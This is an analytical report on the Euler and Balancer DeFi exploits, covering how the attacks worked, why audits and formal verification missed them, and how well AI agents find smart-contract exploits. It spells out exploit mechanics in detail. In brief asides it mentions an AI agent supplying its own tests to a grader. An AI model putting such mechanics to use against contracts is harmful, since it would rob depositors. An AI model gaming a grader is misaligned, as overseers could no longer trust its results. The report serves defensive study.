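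Euler's developers had considered that users might liquidate themselves. They barred an account from liquidating itself, to avoid a class of programming error, but a user could easily create a second account to do it. They also wrote that a liquidation fee made self-liquidation always "net-negative". This is true while the first account is solvent, because the second account gains only what the first loses, and the owner of both pays the fee. But once the first account owes more than it has, any further loss falls on the other depositors, so the owner can profit.

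The donation alone would only have been a way to lose money. The best donation leaves A's health factor at exactly 0.8, where the discount reaches its maximum. A's remaining deposits are then 0.8M / 0.95, or about 0.84M, and B keeps a fifth of that:

profit ≈ 0.168M − E

The attack therefore loses money unless M is at least about six times E. At Euler's limit of 19 times, the profit is 2.2 times the deposit.

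The actual attack on the DAI pool began with a flash loan of 30 million DAI. The security firm BlockSec reconstructed the position of the account that played the part of A:

| Action | eDAI, millions | dDAI, millions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Deposit 20 million DAI | 20 | 0 |
| Mint | 215 | 200 |
| Repay 10 million DAI | 215 | 190 |
| Mint again | 410 | 390 |
| Donate 100 million eDAI | 310 | 390 |

The repayment made room under the 95% limit for another mint. (Each mint added only 195 million eDAI because accumulated interest had made one eDAI worth slightly more than one DAI.) A second contract then liquidated the account and withdrew what it could. The gain on paper exceeded the roughly $8.8 million taken from this pool because Euler could pay out only tokens it had not lent to others.

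The attacker repeated the method with other assets, and the whole attack took about 20 minutes. Rekt News' *Euler Finance* lists losses of $134.6 million in tokens tied to ether, $34 million in the dollar-pegged token USDC, $18.6 million in tokenized bitcoin and $8.9 million in DAI.

*War & Peace*, an account of the attack by Euler's development company, Euler Labs, reports that a trading bot carried out the first theft. The bot detected the attacker's pending transaction, copied it and got the copy executed first. The copied contract could send money only to the attacker's address, so the attacker received it anyway. The bot's owner later apologized. Such bots simulate other people's transactions and copy any that make a profit, so this one could exploit the flaw in Euler without identifying it.

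### A repair that opened a larger hole

Euler launched in December 2021 without `donateToReserves`. Some months later, an outside researcher reported a bug through Euler's bounty program. In a new pool without deposits, the contract did not properly set the exchange rate between eTokens and the underlying asset. Someone who acted just before the first depositor could choose that rate and steal the deposit. All the auditors had missed this bug, though Euler Labs thinks an attack would have caused minimal losses.

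The developers wrote a fix that worked for new pools but not for some existing ones. They added `donateToReserves` to correct the exchange rate in those older pools. An auditor reviewed the change, a proposal called eIP-14 went to Euler's token holders, and the new code was live by July 2022. Rumors after the attack that the function was unaudited were false.

However, most of Euler's audits were older than the function. DeFiSafety, which rates protocols on their security practices, lists reviews by Solidified, Halborn, Certora and Sherlock in 2021 and by Omniscia in March 2022. Certora had also done formal verification. None of this work could have covered the function. After the attack, Omniscia pointed out that the function had been outside the scope of its audits, according to CryptoPotato's *Euler Finance flash loan exploit vulnerability remained on chain for 8 months*.

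Sherlock, the firm that reviewed eIP-14, accepted responsibility for missing the flaw. It also insured Euler, so it stood to lose millions if its review was wrong. The Block's *Crypto auditor Sherlock to pay out $4.5 million to Euler Finance* (2023) reports that Sherlock agreed to the claim within a day and had already paid $3.3 million of it. Sherlock called this the first time an auditor had paid back millions for a "missed vulnerability".

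Euler was a discouraging test of making auditors share the loss. Sherlock had a strong reason to look hard and still missed the flaw. Its payout was about 2% of the loss, but left it with $2.9 million to back $16.5 million of coverage for other protocols, according to DL News. A co-founder called such payouts an existential risk to the firm.

Euler offered a bounty of up to $1 million through the platform Immunefi, but again the bounty did not help. Nobody reported the flaw during the eight months it was in public code. The attacker later told Euler Labs that he had not really considered the bounty and had not been sure the attack would work.

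Users recovered their money because the attacker gave it back. Euler Labs first threatened to offer a $1 million reward for information leading to an arrest unless 90% of the funds came back within a day, then offered to halt its investigation if the attacker returned that share. The attacker sent some ether to a service that hides its origin, some to a victim who had pleaded for help, and some to an address that the U.S. Treasury attributes to North Korean hackers. He returned about $90 million on March 25 and the last of the money on April 3. Roberts (2023), *How an elite team pressured a hacker to return $200 million*, gives a round figure for the total, while Euler Labs puts it at about $240 million. That is more than the original loss because the attacker had converted most of the money to ether, which then rose in price. The company credits its pressure campaign but keeps the methods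 secret, so other protocols can't learn much from it.

*The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (Beyer, 2026) explains that a conventional audit covers one saved version of the code within an agreed scope, so "audited" is a poor description of a protocol that has changed since. Of the 218 incidents Beyer examines, 105 were at protocols with at least one public audit, a criterion Euler would meet on its 2021 reviews alone. Between 2022 and 2025, flaws in initialization and upgrades rose from about 4% to 11% of auditors' published findings, which Beyer links to the spread of upgradeable contracts.

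Training environments change after review too, often because developers patch the grader after finding an exploit. Repairs to coding tests can have flaws of their own. Auditors should report the exact version of the task, workspace and grader they examined.

### The invariant that would have caught it

Each function did what its name described. `mint` created equal deposits and debts, the donation moved deposits to the reserves, and the liquidator of a failing account got the advertised discount. Euler Labs observes that an ordinary user would never want to make their own account fail by donating. That makes the oversight understandable, but an auditor has to ask what happens if someone does want to do this.

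Euler failed to enforce a simple property, that no action may leave the caller's own account insolvent. A tester has to word this property carefully, because a price change can make an account insolvent without any action by its owner, and an owner should be free to repay part of a failing loan even if the account stays unhealthy. A workable version is that no action by an account's owner may both lower the account's health factor and leave it below 1. Liquidation needs an exception, since an account may still be unhealthy after someone else has taken over part of its debt. Euler's rebuilt protocol, which OpenZeppelin (2024) audited, checks accounts at the end of a call and exempts the one under liquidation.

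In the example above, A has $110 in deposits against $100 in debt, and needs at least $105.26 in deposits to pass. Any donation above $4.74 breaks the invariant. The tester can find this with just the mint and the donation, without thinking of a second account, a liquidation discount or a flash loan, and without showing that anyone could profit.

The developer anajuliabit (2023) reproduced the attack in *Euler Finance Incident POC* and found that Euler's developers had written down a stricter form of the invariant in a document in their code repository, but found no test for it. anajuliabit then wrote one, which fails as long as it is allowed to call `donateToReserves`. This test was written with hindsight, but it needed no unusual method. Hacken's *Euler Finance Hack* reports that the existing tests of `donateToReserves` never tried a donation after borrowing or checked the donor's health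 afterward.

Fuzzing can search for such violations automatically. Maple's *Invariants* describes how another lending protocol does this. The protocol's test suite performs random actions and checks every listed property after each one, and separate programs recheck most of the properties on the live blockchain. But the random actions have to include each new function. A fuzzer written for Euler's 2021 code would have kept passing after the 2022 upgrade if nobody had added the new donation function to its actions.

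The flaw is harder to find for a reviewer who reads only the changed lines. The lines that subtract a donation from one balance and add it to another are correct, and the fault is a missing line. The discount that made the fault profitable is in the liquidation code, which the developers had no reason to change for this patch. Checking the patch against its stated purpose would not help much either, because it did allow the developers to correct the old exchange rates.

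A better approach is to compare the new function with older ones that do something similar. The security firm CertiK notes that an ordinary transfer of eTokens calls `checkLiquidity`. A donation also transfers eTokens out of the user's account, so comparing the two functions should have revealed the missing call. Reviewers can make the same comparison when someone adds a new way for an agent to submit files to a grader. If the old route restored the original tests before scoring and the new one does not, the new code may look sound in isolation and still let the agent supply its own tests.

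## Balancer in 2025: what formal verification proved and what it left out

On November 3, 2025, an attacker took more than $100 million from Balancer v2, a decentralized exchange whose code four security firms had reviewed. One of them, Certora, had also proved mathematically that the contracts had certain properties. The attacker exploited a calculation that rounded down where it should have rounded up. The properties Certora had proved did not rule out the losses this error made possible.

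Balancer's post-mortem put the loss at $121.1 million, according to AMBCrypto's *Balancer recovers $45.7M after $121M hack*. CertiK's *Balancer Incident Analysis* puts the total at about $130 million, including losses at Beets and BEX, two exchanges that had copied Balancer's code.

### How the pools set their prices

The attacker targeted Composable Stable Pools, which hold tokens that should trade at a nearly fixed rate. One such pool held ether and osETH, a token that represents ether deposited to earn interest. Under Uniswap's rule, x × y = k, each large trade would move the price too much for such a pair. A stable pool has a flatter price curve and keeps a different quantity, D, constant. For two tokens with balances x and y, the rule is

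4A(x + y) + D = 4AD + D³ / (4xy)

where A controls how flat the curve is. When the balances are equal, D is simply x + y, so it serves as a measure of what the pool holds. When one balance gets close to zero, the last term dominates and that token becomes very expensive. Engineers call D the pool's invariant, although it is a number the contract computes, not a property to test like the one Euler lacked.

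People who supply a pool receive pool tokens, which are shares in its assets. *In-Depth Analysis* (BlockSec, 2025) explains that a pool token's price is D divided by the number of pool tokens outstanding.

Two design choices made the attack possible. Users could swap pool tokens like the other tokens, so swapping one for ether amounted to a withdrawal. They could also batch many swaps and settle only the net result at the end. Until then, they could spend pool tokens they did not have, which gave them something like a free flash loan.

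### An error of less than one unit

Because osETH earns interest, each one was worth about 1.058 ether at the time, so the contract multiplied every osETH amount by 1.058 before applying the formula. Ethereum contracts calculate in whole numbers, with one ether equal to 10¹⁸ units, which meant the contract had to round the product. Its `_upscale` function always rounded down.

Rounding down is the wrong direction when a user asks for an exact amount of osETH and the contract has to work out the charge. Suppose the user asks for 17 units. Their value is 17 × 1.058 = 17.986, which the contract rounds down to 17, an error of about 5.5%. If the user asks for 17 whole osETH, or 17 × 10¹⁸ units, rounding still discards less than one unit, but that is less than one part in 10¹⁹ of the value.

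Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025), writing for the security firm OpenZeppelin, found that the attacker repeatedly made small swaps in an almost empty pool, taking 17 units from a balance of 18. The contract converted the balance of 18 to 19.04, rounded it to 19, and then subtracted 17, so it set the price as though 2 units would remain when only 1 did.

The difference is large when the balance is this close to zero. In a simulation by the researcher 0xvrka, the pool held 374,353 units of the other token at this point. Before fees, the formula charges roughly 0.6 million units of ether for a trade that leaves 2 units of the token being bought, and roughly 1 million for one that leaves 1. An error of less than one unit therefore gave the attacker a discount of nearly 40%. D should have stayed the same, but it fell 19%, from 138,956 to 112,405.

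The attacker chose 17 because each unit adds 0.058 to the product, so 17 units add almost one whole unit, and rounding discards all of it. 0xvrka shows that, in general, the best amount is 1/(rate − 1), rounded down. For two other staking tokens, with rates of about 1.115 and 1.218, this gives 8 and 4, the amounts that BlockSec and CertiK found in the attacker's transactions.

### How repetition made it profitable

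The attacker repeated a cycle of three swaps. One brought the osETH balance down to 18, the next took out 17, and the last put osETH back so that the cycle could start again. In 0xvrka's simulation, D fell as follows:

| Cycles completed | D | Share of starting value |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 137,893 | 100% |
| 1 | 113,097 | 82% |
| 6 | 40,892 | 30% |
| 11 | 15,955 | 12% |
| 21 | 3,807 | 2.8% |
| 30 | 2,445 | 1.8% |

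The early cycles each removed about 18% of what was left, and six of them leave 0.82⁶, or about 30%. Later cycles removed less.

These amounts are worthless in themselves, since 137,893 units is less than a trillionth of an ether. The profit came from the price of pool tokens. For example, in a pool with 1,000 ether and 1,000 pool tokens outstanding, the attacker could start a batch by spending 999 pool tokens they do not have. The pool would stop counting those 999 as outstanding until the attacker bought them back.

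| Step | Ether in pool | Pool tokens outstanding | Price of a pool token |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Start | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.00 |
| Swap 999 borrowed pool tokens for ether | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Repeat the rounding trade | 0.02 | 1 | 0.02 |
| Buy back 999 pool tokens | 20 | 1,000 | 0.02 |

The rounding trades themselves bring in less than 1 ether, but they cut the price of a pool token by 98%. The attacker, who earlier sold 999 pool tokens for 999 ether, then buys them back for about 20 ether and gains about 980. Shrinking the pool first makes the rounding error large, and it lets the attacker reprice the whole supply by distorting the value of only the tiny amount left in the pool.

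CertiK traced the real figures for a pool of ether and wstETH, the staking token with a rate of 1.218. The attacker swapped 6,825.6 borrowed pool tokens for 4,270.8 wstETH and 1,977.1 ether. After 25 cycles, the attacker bought 6,846.0 pool tokens for 11.0 wstETH and 13.2 ether. The price of a pool token had fallen from about 1.05 ether to 0.004.

### What the auditors had seen

Balancer lists eleven reviews of v2 by four firms between 2021 and 2023, and warns that developers changed some of the contracts after review. After the attack, three of the firms, OpenZeppelin, Trail of Bits and Certora, published accounts of their own work, and each had a reputation to protect.

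When OpenZeppelin first reviewed v2, in February and March 2021, `_upscale` only adjusted for a token's decimal places, multiplying by a power of ten, which leaves nothing to round. The developers had written in a comment beside the multiplication that "the impact of this rounding is expected to be minimal", and that there would be none unless someone overrode the scaling function. On July 16, 2021, they overrode it for one type of pool to include exchange rates. In September they did the same for two more, including the future Composable Stable Pool. Much as at Euler, a later change broke an assumption in older code, though Balancer's developers had written the assumption down.

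Brener and colleagues state that the vulnerable code came after OpenZeppelin's audit and was outside its scope. The claim about timing is only partly fair. By their own dates, the first override was in the repository five weeks before OpenZeppelin began its second audit, and developers added another during that audit. The claim about scope is fair, because the firm was reviewing changes to a different pool and its mathematics.

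Trail of Bits came closest to finding the flaw. In April 2021, before the flaw existed, the firm used its fuzzer, Echidna, to find similar rounding problems and wrote Balancer a guide to rounding. That October, according to Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem*, it reported a rounding problem in Balancer's linear pools, a related design. It gave the problem "undetermined severity" because the reviewers could not tell whether anyone could exploit it in those pools as configured. They recommended fuzzing the rounding direction of every calculation. Trail of Bits now says that the attacker used the same vulnerability.

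The firm describes that work as a review of linear pools. According to Balancer's list, the work also covered the Stable Phantom Pool, which the developers later renamed the Composable Stable Pool. If the list is right, the assignment included the direct predecessor of the drained pools.

A label such as "undetermined" is accurate, but a busy developer can easily read it as "probably harmless". It meant only that nobody had yet found a pool state where a difference of one unit mattered. An attacker who can choose the pool's state can find one much more easily than a reviewer who starts from normal balances.

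Trail of Bits reviewed the Composable Stable Pool in September 2022, but the review excluded the Stable Math library, which contains the formula for D. The faulty line was outside that library, though it affects the price only when the library uses the rounded amount. A reviewer who did not examine the library would therefore have seen a one-unit error without seeing its effect on the price.

In August 2023, a researcher called GothicShanon89238 warned Balancer about a rounding error in its linear pools, according to Immunefi's *Balancer Rounding Error Bugfix Review*. An attacker could swap borrowed pool tokens until the pool was nearly empty, exploit the error with repeated small trades to lower the tokens' price, and then buy them back. Immunefi's demonstration took 320,891 DAI in one transaction with no starting capital. Balancer paid the researcher $1 million and got most users to withdraw,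 but attackers still took over $2.12 million after the vulnerability was announced, according to BlockSec.

So the general method of attack had been public for two years when someone used it on the stable pools. Anyone who searched after 2023 for other pools that let users borrow pool tokens, set no minimum balance and rounded in the user's favor would have had a good chance of finding the stable pools.

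### What Certora proved

Certora sells formal verification. Its software, the Certora Prover, takes a contract and a written property and tries to show that no input can violate the property. It either finds a proof, produces a counterexample or fails to finish. Certora worked on the Composable Stable Pool from June to September 2022, and two of its researchers also read the code. Certora's *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025) gives the two main properties it proved:

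- **Supply.** The sum of all users' pool-token balances never exceeds the total supply.
- **Minting.** Nobody can create new pool tokens without a corresponding increase in the pool's assets.

Both properties can hold while an attacker drains the pool. In the example with 1,000 ether, the other holders still have their 1,000 pool tokens at the end and the supply is 1,000, so the supply property holds. The minting property rules out free pool tokens but not ones that are far too cheap, so it holds too, because the attacker paid assets into the pool for each of the 999 tokens bought back.

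The two properties would also have allowed an even cruder theft, in which a function sends all of the pool's ether to whoever calls it and does nothing else. That function creates no pool tokens and changes no pool-token balances, so neither property fails. The properties constrain how many claims on the pool exist, but not what the pool must keep to honor them.

Certora writes that the properties ensured that "user balances always reflected actual underlying assets held by the pool", which is more than those properties imply. Certora's original report, *Stable Pool* (2022), was more careful. It accurately called the contracts correct "with respect to the formal rules" that Balancer and Certora had written. But a depositor who hears that a protocol has been formally verified will rarely read the rules.

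### The two properties that were missing

With hindsight, Certora named two further properties that would have exposed the flaw:

- **Round trip.** Swapping one token into another and back never returns more than the starting amount.
- **Share value.** No user operation lowers the value of one pool token.

The share-value property is D′/N′ ≥ D/N, where N is the number of pool tokens outstanding and primes mark values after the operation. The trade that takes 17 units from a balance of 18 violates this property because it lowers D by 19% and leaves N unchanged.

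The same trade violates the round-trip property. The attacker pays roughly 0.6 million units of ether for the 17 units of osETH, and swapping them straight back would return roughly 0.7 million, according to the formula.

As with Euler's missing invariant, a tester can find the failure without imagining the whole attack, but the test must allow the pool to start nearly empty. It is easy to exclude that case by accident, for example by assuming "realistic" balances of at least one ether.

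Certora says it routinely proves properties like these for lending protocols and exchanges. Trail of Bits cautions that the familiar rule "rounding must favor the protocol" does not cover everything that can happen when a user combines several operations. This is one reason properties about the result of a sequence, such as the round trip, are useful.

### How simplified arithmetic hides an error

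Certora also had to simplify. To price a trade, a stable pool solves the equation for D or for an unknown balance using Newton's method, which starts with a guess and repeatedly improves it. A prover has to check this calculation for every possible balance at once, and it may never finish because long chains of multiplication and division on unknown numbers are hard for such tools.

The usual remedy is abstraction. The verifier replaces a difficult function with a simpler description and proves the property for the rest of the code on that basis. Whether the result also applies to the real code depends on the description. Two ways of describing the scaling step show the difference:

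- f(x) = 1.058x
- f(x) is some whole number greater than 1.058x − 1 and at most 1.058x

The equation f(x) = 1.058x is simple and nearly always close to the real result. But it gives exactly 17.986 for 17 units, and with exact arithmetic throughout, the pool always charges the right price. A prover could then establish the share-value property for the model even though the contract violates it. The looser description allows every result the real function can produce, including 17 for this input, so the prover could not establish the property and might report 17 units as a counterexample. However, loose descriptions can also produce counterexamples that the real code would never allow, and someone has to examine them.

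Certora acknowledges that replacing functions in Stable Math simplified its proofs but can mask small rounding errors that compound. That abstraction alone does not explain why verification missed the flaw. Neither the supply property nor the minting property concerns the price of a swap, so a proof about the exact code would also have missed it. If Certora had added the share-value property but kept the simplified arithmetic, the proof might have succeeded despite the flaw, which would have been worse than having no proof. Choosing a property and choosing a model of the code are separate decisions, and proofs about graders for AI agents also depend on both.

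Balancer v3 makes the arithmetic easier to check. It uses the same precision for all pool operations, sets an explicit rounding direction for each calculation, and no longer lets a pool hold its own pool tokens for trading. Certora proved a round-trip rule for a simplified v3 pool, but says the rule does not exclude every exploit. Certora added tests where the calculations were too complex to prove. Trail of Bits independently confirmed that v3 did not have the v2 flaw.

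### Could fuzzing have found it?

A fuzzer runs the actual code, so it needs no simplified arithmetic. Trail of Bits' *Why fuzzing over formal verification?* (2024) argues that this often makes it the better choice. The firm's fuzzer took minutes on a laptop to find two bugs that others had found by formal verification. One, a violation of a basic accounting property of DAI, had been in live code for four years. Trail of Bits, which makes fuzzers, already knew which properties to test, so the comparison shows more about checking a good property once someone has written it than about finding unknown flaws.

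For Balancer, the choice of inputs would have mattered just as much. Suppose a fuzzer picks balances evenly between 0 and 1,000 ether. The chance of a balance below 100 units is about one in ten billion billion, so the test could run for years without reaching the flaw. Real fuzzers often try extreme values deliberately, but only if the tester allows them. The security firm Ackee makes the same point and recommends manually steering the fuzzer toward such states. It also describes differential fuzzing, in which a second program computes each price with high precision and the test compares the two results.

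The tester then has to decide how large a difference is acceptable. Ignoring differences of up to one unit in the scaled amount would have hidden this flaw, even though that tolerance seems reasonable. A limit on the relative error in the final price would have exposed it, because the attacker paid nearly 40% too little. Barda, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *How an Attacker Drained $128M from Balancer Through Rounding Error Exploitation*, blame tests that check single operations and not the combined effect of many. That explains why the loss was so large, but the underlying error was visible in a single operation, in a state that ordinary tests leave out.

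A proof that checked the right property and modeled the arithmetic faithfully would have covered all the tiny balances without anyone having to think of them. It makes sense to fuzz most intensively the parts that a proof has simplified, as Trail of Bits also suggests.

### Monitoring and pauses

Monitoring can work without anyone knowing the flaw in advance, but it takes time. According to Barda and colleagues, the attacker drained $128.64 million in under 30 minutes, including about $63 million from two pools in a single transaction. According to Certora's timeline, its staff noticed the attack half an hour after it began and identified the cause more than two hours later. That was far too late to stop the main theft, but still useful against imitators.

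How early a monitor could detect the attack also depended on what it measured. The transaction that exploited the rounding error credited the stolen tokens to an account inside Balancer's vault, the contract that holds every pool's tokens, and the attacker withdrew them in a later transaction. BlockSec thinks this was probably meant to avoid detection. An alarm for a sudden fall in the price of a pool token could have gone off at the first transaction, while one for large withdrawals would have gone off only at the second.

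An alarm helps only if a person or system can respond to it. ForkLog reports, from Balancer's preliminary findings, that an emergency system run by the security company Hypernative automatically suspended the newest stable pools, v6, and that these pools avoided heavy losses. The older v5 pools suffered most because Balancer's power to pause them had expired. Payment Expert's *Open source proves vital in $128m Balancer hack* (2025) quotes Balancer making the same point about pools that had been running for several years. Immunefi notes that Balancer had still been able to pause v5 pools in response to the 2023 bug.

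The expiry was deliberate, and there is a real argument for it: someone who can pause a pool can also trap its users' money, by mistake or under pressure, so a depositor may prefer a contract that nobody can stop. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) weighs this trade-off using 705 exploits. It finds that narrow interventions, such as freezing one account or disabling one function, contained attacks no less successfully than broad ones and were slightly faster at the median. This supports a limited, lasting power to stop swaps while leaving withdrawals open. That power would not have fully solved the problem at Balancer, where a swap for pool tokens was itself a kind of deposit or withdrawal.

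Organizations outside Balancer used emergency powers to recover much of the stolen money. StakeWise, which issues osETH, destroyed about $19 million of the token in the attacker's wallets so that it could compensate users. The Berachain blockchain halted, and the operator of a trading bot who had intercepted about $12 million there promised to return it. The Sonic blockchain froze $3.3 million, but CertiK reports that the attacker got around the freeze. *[BIP-892] Distribution of Rescued Funds from Balancer v2 November 3rd 2025 Attacks* lists another $3.9 million that outsiders rescued and $4.1 million that Balancer and Certora removed from vulnerable pools before anyone else could. AMBCrypto reports that these efforts protected or recovered $45.7 million in total.

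### Limits inside the contract

A limit that the contract itself enforces works even if nobody notices the attack. Barda and colleagues point out that Balancer never checked how much D had changed. A contract could reject any swap that lowers the value of a pool token by more than, say, 0.01%, which would have stopped the attack at the first rounding trade. This would check the share-value property during each swap instead of proving it in advance. The check adds a little computation to every swap, and an attacker may try to stay just below the threshold, so the trading fee has to exceed the loss that the threshold allows.

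Some blockchains can apply such checks from outside the contract. Elem and Talmon describe the Phylax Credible Layer, in which developers register conditions that must never occur. The operator that orders transactions simulates each transaction and drops any that would cause one of these conditions. Euler was among the first users, with a rule about account health. Elem and Talmon say the system has no false positives by construction, but this is true only relative to the conditions as written. A badly worded condition would still block honest transactions, and the system can't block a harmful transaction that no condition covers.

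Enforcing a minimum balance would have been even simpler. The attack needed a balance of a few units, and no honest trader has reason to leave a pool in that state. If the contract had rejected swaps that left fewer than a million units of a token (a trillionth of an ether, for example), rounding could have changed that balance by at most about one part in a million. Repeating the trade would then normally have cost more in fees than it gained.

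Trail of Bits also recommends rate limits, which cap how much can leave in a given period and require the fewest assumptions about the attack. A cap of 5% of a pool's assets an hour would have left 95% in place after the first hour, whether the cause was rounding, a false price or something nobody had thought of. It would also have stopped an honest depositor with a tenth of the pool from withdrawing everything at once, and in a panic the first people to withdraw would have used up the allowance. Balancer would have needed to base the cap on the actual assets leaving the pool, not on D, which the attacker could manipulate, and to check it during the batch as well as after it.

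## How audit findings compare with real losses, and what AI attackers cost

Euler and Balancer each lost more than $100 million after several audits, but two cases are too few to show whether audits work in general. Beyer's study has the broadest data on this question. It covers January 2022 to March 2026 and compares 23,818 findings from the public reports of 22 security firms with 218 thefts totaling $7.76 billion.

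### What auditors report and what thieves take

Some of Beyer's categories appear on both sides, and the two most expensive ones hardly appear in audit reports at all:

| Cause | Share of findings | Share of losses |
|---|---:|---:|
| Logic errors | 14.6% | 3.8% |
| Access control (who may call a function) | 9.8% | 12.8% |
| Price manipulation | 4.3% | 8.6% |
| Stolen keys | almost none | 24.4% |
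| Phishing and similar deception | almost none | 19.5% |

Stolen keys and phishing together make up about 44% of the losses. Beyer's headline figure of 49.6% also includes thefts through compromised software suppliers and attacks on voting. The voting attacks arguably shouldn't be counted, since Beanstalk's faulty voting rule was in the contract, where auditors could read it.

Beyer concludes that an audit covers much less than people take "security" to mean. This is plainly right for stolen keys, because reading a contract doesn't show an auditor how its owners store their keys. In the largest theft, in February 2025, attackers took about $1.44 billion from the exchange Bybit by tricking the people who approved its transfers into signing a disguised change to a wallet contract. Auditors had reviewed the contract but not the approval screen. Centralized exchanges like Bybit, which are companies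 and not DeFi protocols, account for 29% of all losses.

For flaws in the code itself, the comparison is much harder to interpret. Findings are counted, and auditors rated 60% of them low-severity or informational, while losses are measured in dollars and half come from eight thefts. If auditors reliably catch a type of flaw and developers fix it, that type will also produce many findings and few losses. The figures for logic errors could therefore mean that auditors waste time on them, or that auditors are good at finding them. Price manipulation's share of losses is twice its share of findings, but that doesn't prove auditors neglect it.

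### Do audits reduce the risk?

The 105 thefts from protocols with an earlier public audit are 48% of the total by number and 55% by value. That sounds damning, but it means little without knowing how many protocols had audits and were never robbed. Let s be the share of victims with an audit, and a the share of all protocols with one. Then

risk with audit / risk without = [s / (1 − s)] × [(1 − a) / a]

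Beyer's figures give s / (1 − s) = 105 / 113 = 0.93. Beyer has no count of the protocols that weren't robbed, so a, the share of all protocols that had audits, is unknown. Audited protocols were 2.8 times as likely to be robbed as unaudited ones if a was a quarter, but less than a third as likely if a was three quarters.

A fair comparison needs protocols of similar size as well as a good estimate of *a*, because thieves prefer protocols that hold a lot of money, and those can more easily afford an audit. The share by value is also sensitive to a single case, falling from 55% to 45% without Bybit.

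Beyer is right not to conclude from these figures that audits fail, but goes too far in claiming that most thefts from audited protocols had causes outside the audit's scope. The evidence is a list of the twelve largest thefts, nine of which Beyer classifies as out of scope. One of the nine is apparently Fei/Rari, where the attacker used reentrancy, which means calling a contract again before it has finished updating its records. Auditors have looked for this since the 2010s. Another is Beanstalk. Removing both leaves seven, though those seven still account for 78% of the money lost in the twelve thefts. The list is weak evidence about the other 93 thefts. Beyer works for Oak Security, an audit firm, and such firms stand to gain from the study's recommendation that clients buy reviews of their operations as well as their code, although it may still be good advice.

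A few studies have a comparison group. In their 2022 *SoK*, Zhou and colleagues matched attacks to a list of 776 protocols. Attackers had hit 23 of the 563 audited protocols (4.1%) and 33 of the 213 unaudited ones (15.5%), a rate nearly four times as high. Yet 41% of the victims had been audited, which is not far from Beyer's 48%. Audited protocols can therefore make up a large share of victims even if their risk is much lower.

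Zhou and colleagues call their result a rough approximation because it rests on 56 matched incidents. They also took audit status from databases as of June 2022, after the attacks, so a protocol that bought its first audit after a theft may count as audited. Teams that pay for audits may also be more careful in other ways, which would make audits look more effective than they are. This difference between teams may also skew a finding by Exponential, a startup that rates DeFi risks. DL News reports that Exponential found protocols without a published audit were 68% more likely to suffer hacks and similar events.

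Landsman, Lyandres and colleagues (2025) studied a larger sample of over 4,000 protocols launched between 2020 and 2025, with a less encouraging result. According to a summary by Lyandres (2024), since updated, an audit at launch is not significantly associated with the chance of a later breach or with the losses from hacks. However, whether a team bought an audit depended on its protocol's design, risk exposure and code. If teams with riskier protocols are more likely to buy one, the comparison could hide a real benefit. That benefit could also fade as developers change the code after launch, as they did at Euler. Still, the size of this sample is a good reason not to rely on the fourfold difference.

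Many reported flaws also don't lead to thefts. In a 2021 study that Beyer cites, Perez and Livshits looked at 23,327 contracts that six analysis tools had flagged as vulnerable. Attackers had exploited fewer than 2% of them, and most of the money at risk was in a small number of contracts. Some of the warnings were presumably false. Others may have been correct, but the contracts held too little money to be worth a skilled person's time. Those contracts become worth attacking if searching for flaws becomes cheap enough.

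### The price of an automated search

Xiao, Killian and colleagues, in a project with Anthropic, measured what AI attackers cost in late 2025. They started with 9.4 million contracts deployed over six months on Binance Smart Chain, a blockchain that runs Ethereum-style contracts. They kept tokens with recent trades, public source code and at least $1,000 of liquidity on exchanges. That left 2,849 contracts, none with a known flaw. The AI agents attacked private copies of the blockchain, so no real money was at risk.

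Agents running Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 both found two new flaws. One was in a token that gave its holders a share of every transaction. Its developers forgot to mark the function that estimated this reward as read-only, so each call credited the caller with extra tokens. The other was in a token-launching service that shared trading fees with a beneficiary. If a token's creator had not named a beneficiary, any caller could supply an address and withdraw the fees. A real attacker independently did so four days after the agent's discovery and took about $1,000.

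The two exploits were worth $3,694 in simulation, and running GPT-5 on all the contracts cost $3,476 in API fees, or $1.22 each. With p as the share of contracts where the agent succeeds, v as the average takings and c as the cost of a run, the expected profit per contract is

p × v − c = (2 / 2,849) × $1,847 − $1.22 ≈ $0.08

That profit is small, but because the search roughly breaks even, a small change in cost changes the profit a lot. Halving c would raise it to about $0.69 per contract, nearly nine times as much. Xiao and colleagues report that the number of tokens (word fragments, not coins) needed for a successful exploit fell by about two thirds over four generations of Claude models, in just under six months.

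Two successes are too few for a reliable average. If the agent had missed the flaw in the reward function, which was worth about $2,500, the search would have lost more than $2,000. The calculation also leaves out the labor of building the agent. But the researchers used only simple filters, and a real attacker could save money by skipping contracts that look unpromising.

An earlier system, A1, had similar costs. In *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*, Gervais and Zhou (2025) gave a language model tools to read a contract's code and state, write an attack and run it on a copy of the blockchain. The model saw the result and could revise the attack, with up to five attempts in all. A1 reproduced 17 of the 27 attacks (63%) in a standard test set, while an established fuzzer reproduced 10. A1 got credit for an attack if any of six models reproduced it in either of two runs. The best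 single model, OpenAI's o3-pro, succeeded in 54% of its runs on a slightly larger set, at an average of $3.59 a run. Of the $9.33 million in total takings, $8.59 million came from Uranium Finance, the exchange whose check was off by a factor of 100.

### How good are the attackers?

Benchmark results from 2026 vary widely, mostly because the benchmarks give agents different amounts of help. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes a test built from 117 flaws that human auditors had reported. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0% at exploiting them, while GPT-5, released about six months earlier, scored 33.3%. Agents did worse when asked to list flaws, and sometimes stopped after finding one. OpenZeppelin (2026) found that the test included at least four supposedly high-severity issues that nobody could exploit in practice.

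Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, suspected that the models had seen many of these flaws during training, so they collected 22 real thefts that happened after every model they tested had been released. The best agent identified the flaw in 65% of cases, but when five agents each attacked all 22 targets, none of the 110 attempts made a profit.

This seems to conflict with the results of Xiao and colleagues, whose best agent exploited 13 of 20 contracts that real attackers hit after the agent's training data ended. But they allowed eight attempts per contract and supplied the source code, details of the contract's balances, and a million units of the blockchain's currency to attack with. Peng, Wu and Zhou's agents had to fetch the blockchain's state and prepare the tokens for the attack themselves. Their score of zero shows that a complete attack was still difficult in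 March 2026 for agents with little preparation. A criminal who builds good tools once can reuse them on every target, so Xiao and colleagues' setup is probably closer to the real threat.

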